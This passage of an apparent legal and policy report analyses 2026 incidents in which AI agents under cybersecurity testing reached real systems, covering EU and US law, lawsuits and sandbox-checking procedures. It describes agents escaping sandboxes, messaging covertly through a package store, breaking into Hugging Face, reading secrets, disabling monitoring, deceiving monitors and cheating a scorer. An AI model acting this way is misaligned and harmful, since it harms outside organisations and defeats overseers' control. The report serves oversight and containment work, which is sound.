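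Under this theory, the Commission would not have to show that an escaping agent had entered the market, or that an accident was a real-world trial. It would ask whether the company had properly assessed the risk that a model under test could reach outsiders. Article 55's reference to development supports this approach. The company would still need to have had Article 55 duties for that model. The case should be strongest for a model that was already on sale, and weakest for one that the company had neither released nor used for ordinary work.

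The companies could also argue that a fine would punish them retroactively. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026, after the incidents that the companies disclosed in July. The Commission could answer that a poor risk assessment remains a breach until the company corrects it, which may be why the second round of questions covered changes. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and had not found either company in breach of the Act.

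## Reporting duties and liability for tests in the United States

American law has no general exemption for AI research like the one in the EU's AI Act, and it has few rules written for AI tests. Officials and victims therefore have to rely on state reporting laws, consumer protection, public nuisance, negligence and anti-hacking laws. Most of these apply whether or not a company was running a test, but each has conditions that the 2026 incidents may not meet.

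### California's duties on internal use

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*) on 29 September 2025. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

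The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it, so the law can apply to tests.

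A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk. It must follow its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

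The law does not define "internal use", though an evaluation that a company runs on its own model probably qualifies. The bigger limitation is that each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises little about its test environments has little to comply with. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check the results.

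Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### The carve-out for evaluations

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours when someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident, which the table compares with the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

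| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, causing death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the harm was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because there was a loss of control but no known injury |
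| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable |

The enacted text adds a condition to the last kind: the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for evaluations is narrow and covers only behavior that the test was designed to elicit. If a developer tests whether a model will secretly switch off a monitor, and it does, the developer does not have to report it. But a hacking exercise against a fictional company is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. If an agent in that exercise deceives the developer's monitors to get out of the test environment, the exception should not apply.

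The exception is harder to apply when an agent escapes a test of deception and keeps deceiving its developer from a third party's server. The developer could argue that all of this happened in "the context of an evaluation". A court could reasonably find that the context ended when the agent left the test environment, but the wording does not settle the question. Drafters could settle it by limiting the exception to behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

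The law did not cover the July incidents, mainly for reasons other than the carve-out. Anthropic's agents got out through an open path and did not need to deceive anyone, so their break-ins fell outside the definition. OpenAI's agents are a closer case because they tried to hide what they had done, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

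Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to choose it over his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A break-in during a test could have met that standard even if it injured no one. But while SB 1047 would also have required developers to assess a model's dangers before using it, it made an exception for models used only for training or reasonable evaluation.

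In August, OpenAI also said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The simplest amendment would require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if this causes no harm.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the 2026 incidents.

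The bill that New York's legislature first passed defined safety incidents broadly, much as SB 1047 did. Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced most of the text with wording close to California's, so a break-in that injures nobody will probably be hard to fit into New York's law too. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but it applies only to incidents that the company has to report. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

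### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising close monitoring and secure sandboxes, and of withholding information from his investigators. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI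 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The claim about misleading promises is probably the easiest to prove, since a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. But that claim would not work against a developer that had made no promises. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

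A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Unlike the paint, which was still on the walls, the attack on Hugging Face ended after about two and a half days. Bonta needs to show a continuing danger to obtain an order against a nuisance, so the other losses of control matter to his case.

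The complaint also criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards during experiments on its models, although capability tests often depend on doing so. Bonta's case is stronger if the fault is removing safeguards without adequate containment and monitoring.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in penalties between them. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer whom OpenAI misled. The court order would probably do more than the penalties to make future tests safer because it could require specific safeguards, though it would bind only OpenAI.

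Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI points out that it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps could persuade a judge that the danger has passed. But Boone also reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

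No judge has ruled on the allegations in this case, and defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court. A public-interest nonprofit had already sued OpenAI in a California court over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

### Unfair or deceptive practices under federal law

Some of the experts in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) say the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat break-ins by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive practice, which would let it investigate and fine the agents' developers.

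The agency would rely on a 1914 law, since amended, that forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, such as a false claim that a company tests its models in isolation. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

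An unfairness claim does not depend on what a company promised or whether its product was on sale. The FTC has brought such claims for years against companies whose poor security let hackers reach customers' data. An organisation that an agent attacks cannot reasonably avoid the injury, because it does not know about the test. Substantial injury is harder to show. At Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets, and the FTC would have to show how this harmed consumers or was likely to harm them.

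Even if the FTC could show all this, it probably could not fine the company immediately, because a first violation of the general ban usually does not carry a fine. The agency instead obtains an order requiring better practices and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Why hacking laws may not apply

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. In the 2026 incidents, nobody at the companies told the agents to attack real organisations or knew that they were doing so.

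Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's incidents would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of their work, because the law attributes the employee's intent to the company. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it has no intent that the law can attribute to the company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current CFAA to address these hacks.

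Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. This is a good argument that later incidents are foreseeable, but it does not quite fit the CFAA, because knowing that an agent might break into some computer is different from intentionally accessing a particular one. Even the statute's offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. The argument would work best against a company that saw an agent attacking a real system and let it continue.

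### Negligence

Negligence does not require intent. The victim must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss. Some experts Johnson interviewed prefer civil lawsuits for such cases. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous agents is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

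American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that loss. In Anthropic's review, about one in 23,500 runs with possible internet access led to a break-in. If a break-in cost its victim $50,000, the expected loss would be about $2 per run. One check of the connections can cover thousands of runs, so skipping it would look careless. This reasoning works well for leaks but is harder to apply to an escape through an unknown flaw, because the victim would have to identify a precaution, such as better monitoring, that would have stopped the agent.

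Pusateri's remark that every major laboratory faces the same problem would not be a complete defence. Courts consider what is normal in an industry, but they can find that the whole industry was careless.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover purely financial losses, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. An organisation that spends money investigating an intrusion could face the same objection. Victims can sue under the CFAA, but not over negligently designed software.

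Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is too weak for advanced AI. Weil proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Victims of an escape would not have to identify which precaution the developer failed to take, but they would still have to discover the intrusion and trace it to a developer.

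### Bills in Congress

Members of the House of Representatives unveiled a "kill switch" bill within two days of OpenAI's first announcement on 21 July. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed security standards for companies with AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

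The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, directly addresses the problem of intent. 葉 reports that it would amend the CFAA to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Operators would be liable if they knowingly let their agents cause damage recklessly. Both state attorneys general and the federal government could bring cases.

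This bill would not need a simulation exemption, because an agent that attacks a fictional company on a closed network does not damage anyone else's computer. If the agent escaped the network, the court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions, and a well-tested sandbox would count in the developer's favour. Without the words "should have known" in the bill, a company could protect itself by never testing whether its agents can hack.

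But "should have known" is a low standard for a crime, especially since Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Legislators could reserve prison for people who knowingly ignored an open connection, and use civil liability for carelessness. The bill also faces political obstacles. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI rules as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

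### Liability after harm or permission before a test

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before running a test, unlike California's rules for testing driverless cars on public roads.

| | Liability after harm | Permission before testing |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | Carelessness that the company expects to pay for | Starting a test without meeting the regulator's conditions |
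| Who can use it | Victims who can prove a loss; attorneys general and the FTC | A regulator with the staff and expertise to judge test environments |
| Main cost | Victims may wait years for a result | Every applicant waits, including those with safe tests |
| If nobody detects the harm | The company pays nothing | The conditions still apply, but a hidden leak can continue |

Liability lets developers choose their own precautions, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. It works less well if a company cannot pay for the damage. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, also points out that liability does not cover agents with no owner. This is a smaller problem for tests, because whoever set up the test can be held responsible.

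A more serious weakness of liability is that some harm goes undetected. If people discover only one break-in in four, a developer that fully compensates every known victim pays for about a quarter of the harm it causes. A court could in theory multiply the damages by four, but nobody knows the true proportion. Liability can also discourage a company from searching its own records, and Anthropic found its July incidents only through such a search.

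Requiring permission might not have prevented those incidents either, because Anthropic and Irregular would probably have told a regulator in good faith that their environments were closed. An inspector would have had to test the connections independently to find the mistake.

Legislators could combine liability with a duty for companies to search their test records for access to outside systems and report what they find. A company should owe more for failing to search or report than for an incident it reports promptly. Otherwise, it will still have a reason not to look. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Extending that protection to anyone who reports an agent's access to an outside system would give the state a source of information independent of the company and the victim.

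## Checking that a test environment is closed

Reporting duties and liability can only work once somebody knows that an agent has reached a real system. For months before July 2026, Anthropic told its models in good faith that they were in a simulation without internet access, when they were actually online.

### How a simulation can stay connected unnoticed

The fictional company in a hacking exercise consists of ordinary servers with made-up names and files. Network settings, which someone else may have chosen, determine whether an agent can also reach the internet. If a wrong setting leaves the internet reachable, the agent still finds its fictional target, attacks it and gets a score. Unless the agent uses the open connection, the results look just as they would on a sealed network.

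*Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing company Irregular's own account of what went wrong, reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and normally has 48 to 72 hours to deliver the results. Staff who looked closely at the first few runs would probably have seen nothing unusual.

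### What Anthropic found in July

Anthropic began reviewing its records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. It had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

All three incidents took place in or through Irregular's environments. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and also to a "misconfiguration" that neither knew about. Writing down what each company expects can clear up a misunderstanding, but only testing the connection can reveal an unknown misconfiguration. Anthropic says either company could have caught the problem sooner by checking internet access before the tests, watching the logs during them or reading the records more thoroughly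 afterwards. The incidents were leaks, not escapes, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the database of the company that shared its fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package described earlier, then used login details from one of the systems that ran the package to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application.

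An operator cannot count on complaints from outsiders to reveal that a test environment is open. The incidents went back to April, and the two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed them. The package registry's security system had removed the malicious package, but the removal did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection.

### What the numbers mean

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently of the others, the chance of completing 10,000 runs without a break-in would be (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000, or about 65%.

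But the runs were not independent. Four of the six came from one scenario, and runs in the same environment usually share their network settings. Suppose one environment in 100 has an open connection, and one in 235 runs in such an environment ends in a break-in. The average is still one break-in per 23,500 runs. But a developer that carries out all 10,000 runs in a single environment has a 99% chance of no break-ins and a 1% chance of about 43. This clustering makes prevention easier, since one check of the settings can protect the whole batch.

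One in 23,500 is also not a general rate for AI agents. In July, Anthropic did not say how many of the 141,006 runs had an internet connection, and the rate can be much higher when all of them do. In UK AISI's exercise with deliberate internet access, about one run in 12 went beyond what the testers had authorised. Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, in which the same model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30% of the time. These rates are not general either, because the recreated task could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope.

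### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The agent missed a set from runs in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

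The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The final count was four incidents in seven runs, all in environments built by the same partner. The harm was also worse than Anthropic's July account suggested, because Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, but still believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

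Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. That looks roughly 3,000 times safer than one in 23,500, even though it includes the original six runs plus one more. A developer could make its record look better by adding harmless transcripts to the total. An inspector should therefore ask how many runs had an open connection, and how many of those went wrong.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search this large. This is a good reason to put most of the effort into checks before a test, since even a university group can find out whether its test machine can load a web page.

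### The same leak at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's exercises. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used login details to operate the site. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) in early August that a similar case had occurred. In a statement carried by CTV News, the company said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

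Irregular maintains that all its customers' disclosures concern one issue, which originated in a single scenario. In that scenario, its engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real website's domain. This explains why models from several developers attacked the same kind of target, but it does not explain all of Anthropic's incidents, which took place in different scenarios. All of those scenarios had an open internet connection, so agents could still have reached the internet from the others if Irregular had only changed the company's name.

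### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Another leak disclosed in August happened while Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a misconfiguration left the sandbox's outgoing internet access open. The model went to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and copied the answers to the test without breaking into any system.

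Paganini (2026) reports in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the sandbox blocked most other sites. A tester who tried two or three popular news sites could easily have concluded that the sandbox was closed.

According to Callahan, Frontier blames the model's missing guardrails, while UK AISI blames the way Frontier configured the sandbox, which Frontier had built with UK AISI's software. UK AISI has an interest in defending its software, but it has the better argument about containment, because Frontier controlled the settings and could have tested them. A model's guardrails are only a backup to containment. Moonshot, the model's developer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

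### A checking procedure

The operator should first list every path between the test environment and the outside world, including the ones it intends to allow. The list should include any service that supplies software packages, since OpenAI's agents got out through one in July, and any person who passes on an agent's messages. Anthropic now wants outside testers, by default, to allow only the connection to the model and to keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox. If a contractor runs the test, both companies should sign the list. This might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, but the list would still miss any connection that neither company knew about.

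Someone therefore has to test the paths from inside, using the same machine and permissions as the agent. They should try a wide range of outside addresses and services, and only the connections on the list should work. A faulty testing tool could make an open path look shut, so they should first try the tool on a machine known to be online. Frontier recommends blocking all connections by default and allowing only the few that a test needs. This is safer than blocking sites one by one, because nobody has to think of every site in advance.

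Anthropic now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. When it examined recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Anthropic also asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to get out. People supervise this closely, with internet access switched off and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. This can reveal flaws that a simple connection test would miss, though a failed attempt does not prove that the sandbox is secure. The exercise makes sense for a developer's most capable models but would be excessive for a small model on an offline laptop.

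The operator should also check that the task is possible. In two of Anthropic's three July incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its fictional target before it turned to real ones. UK AISI found that errors in some of its prompts had led agents to conclude that the task could not be solved within the permitted scope. Correcting such errors would help, but some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

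Invented names also need checking. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but it missed a little-known domain. It now recommends repeating the search before each run, because people keep registering new domains. It is more reliable for the operator to register the invented domain itself, so that no one else can own it. The operator could also use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve for this purpose, though an agent might then realise that the company is fictional. Neither method is enough without a closed connection, because an agent can still reach other sites. In one of Irregular's runs, a model moved on to a real site whose name was only similar to the invented one.

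The agent's instructions should state which systems it may attack and which it must leave alone. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did this. Anthropic now recommends giving an order, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access. If the connection is in fact open, the order still applies, but a false claim gives the agent a reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. This is encouraging, but an agent may still disobey its instructions.

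During a closed test, the operator should watch the network records for successful connections to any address that is not on the list. Any such connection is a problem, even if the agent only loads a harmless web page, so the monitor does not need to judge whether an action looks malicious. That helps because, as Irregular explains, its logs are hard to monitor when the agents are supposed to attack things and ordinary security software raises alarms about legitimate behaviour.

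Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can fail. When Anthropic ran new monitors of this kind on the transcripts of its incidents, they missed the malicious package because the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Network records do not depend on that reasoning. UK AISI noticed its incident through general monitoring of data leaving its systems, three days after the evaluation began, and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a fairly slow alarm could have interrupted some of them.

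### Evidence for an inspector

An inspector should ask for records that would look different if the environment were open. A statement that the sandbox has no internet access is not enough, because Anthropic's prompts contained the same statement.

| Check | Evidence to request | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| List of outside paths | A list signed by the developer and any contractor, with a reason for each path | A misunderstanding about internet access, but not a connection that neither company knew about |
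| Connection test from inside | Dated results for each path, and the version of the settings in use | The open connections at Irregular; Frontier's too, if the test included GitHub |
| Possible task | A record of a successful solution within the permitted scope | The unreachable targets in two of Anthropic's July incidents |
| Name check | A search from the day of the run, or proof that the operator owns the domain | The clash with a real company's name, but not the other incidents |
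| Permitted targets | The agent's complete instructions | The missing limits in all four of Anthropic's incidents, though an agent might have ignored them |
| Network records | Logs from equipment that the agent cannot alter, and the result of a trial alarm | Any of these leaks, but only after an agent had started to use the connection |

To run a trial alarm, the inspector can ask staff to send a harmless request to an unlisted address during a test. If the request gets through, the environment is open, and if nobody notices the attempt, the monitoring does not work.

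Reading a random sample of transcripts is a poor substitute for these checks. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Someone who read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six break-ins. A connection test on the right machine could have revealed the problem before the first break-in.

The inspector should also repeat the tests after a company says it has fixed a leak. Irregular says it has fixed the problems, but CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company provided few details.

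### Who answers for a contractor's environment

Willison quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed Irregular's misconfiguration. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A victim's chances of compensation should not depend on which attitude a developer takes.

Both companies have some control over the risk. The contractor sets up the environment, while the developer supplies a model without its usual safeguards and can withhold it until it sees evidence of containment. The law could require the contractor to check the environment and the developer to review the results before giving access to the model. A victim could then claim the full loss from either company, and the two could divide the cost between them. The victim would not need to find out who had chosen the wrong setting. The trading rules described earlier are simpler, and keep a firm fully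 responsible for its tests even if it rents the environment.

Developers have started to set their own conditions for testing. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to its new practices, which it says it also follows internally. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access, and sets rules for login details, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. These are sensible subjects for a contract, but someone whose website an agent attacks is not a party to that contract and usually cannot enforce it.

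Giving developers more control over outside testers could also make the testers less independent. A developer might use a minor fault in a sandbox as an excuse to withhold its model from a critical evaluator. To limit this risk, the law could let the developer see only the evidence about containment, not the evaluator's findings, and have an independent assessor settle any dispute.

A contractor with several customers can also pass the same mistake on to all of them. Irregular informed OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. That is fairly quick, but a rule could require contractors to warn their customers within hours and require every customer to pause its tests in the affected environment.

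Contracts do not help when the tester does not need the developer's permission. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it without an agreement with Moonshot. Whoever runs the test environment must therefore have the basic duty to check its connections, even if the developer does not know about the test.

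## Detecting and stopping an agent that gets out

Checks before a run do little to prevent an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents used previously unknown flaws to break out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but each time the work soon continued.

### Eight weeks of warnings

By 26 May, while OpenAI was training new research models, its agents had gained internet access they were not meant to have by exploiting flaws in the internal store from which they installed software packages. They also left messages for one another there, although they were supposed to work separately. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know how significant it was.

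On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They could see that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the store, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' login details and replaced it with a rebuilt version that blocked the known weaknesses. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

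Some of the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July an agent found 14 working sets of login details that had leaked onto the web, and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it.

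Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It knew an AI agent was responsible but described the model as "still not known", in a passage Willison quotes. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

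A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. The timestamps that OpenAI has published give these delays:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First unintended internet access, 26 May | OpenAI takes the package store offline, 5 July | 40 days |
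| Staff let the run continue, 27 June | The intrusion at Hugging Face begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| The rebuilt store goes online, 6 July | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | 47 hours |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | A security tool alerts staff, 19 July | 11½ days |
| The intrusion begins, 11 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| The alert of 19 July | Staff begin to stop the runs, the same day | 5½ hours |

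After regaining internet access, the agents took just over three days to extract the first secrets from Hugging Face. Even taking five and a half hours to respond, staff could have prevented the intrusion if an alert had reached them on 8 or 9 July. But that delay was too long to protect OpenAI's own systems, where agents read 956 stored secrets between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs. These included login details for the company's security monitoring tool.

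### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days in July and August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package store, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

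About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, which may matter in the European Commission's inquiry.

In its first announcement, OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

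Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many recognised that doing so was outside their task. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. They believed that the research into cheating would be useful, and they tended to help other agents. Although a few refused, people writing rules for agents cannot rely on them to stop one another.

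Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer could watch an agent more closely when it runs for a long time on a task that no model has solved.

The investigators had good evidence about what the agents did. They worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimate that these covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose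 transcript they were reading. They also made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators noticed no lies from them but could not rule out that they had lied. The broad numbers seem reliable, but the accounts of what particular agents were thinking should be treated with more caution.

### The monitoring that did not cover the test

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors that could probably have caught the agents. This software reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, the monitors covered many training runs and most of the coding work that agents did inside the company, but not these evaluations.

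Besides the classifiers, OpenAI had left out other protections it uses in its products, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The reviewing model would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

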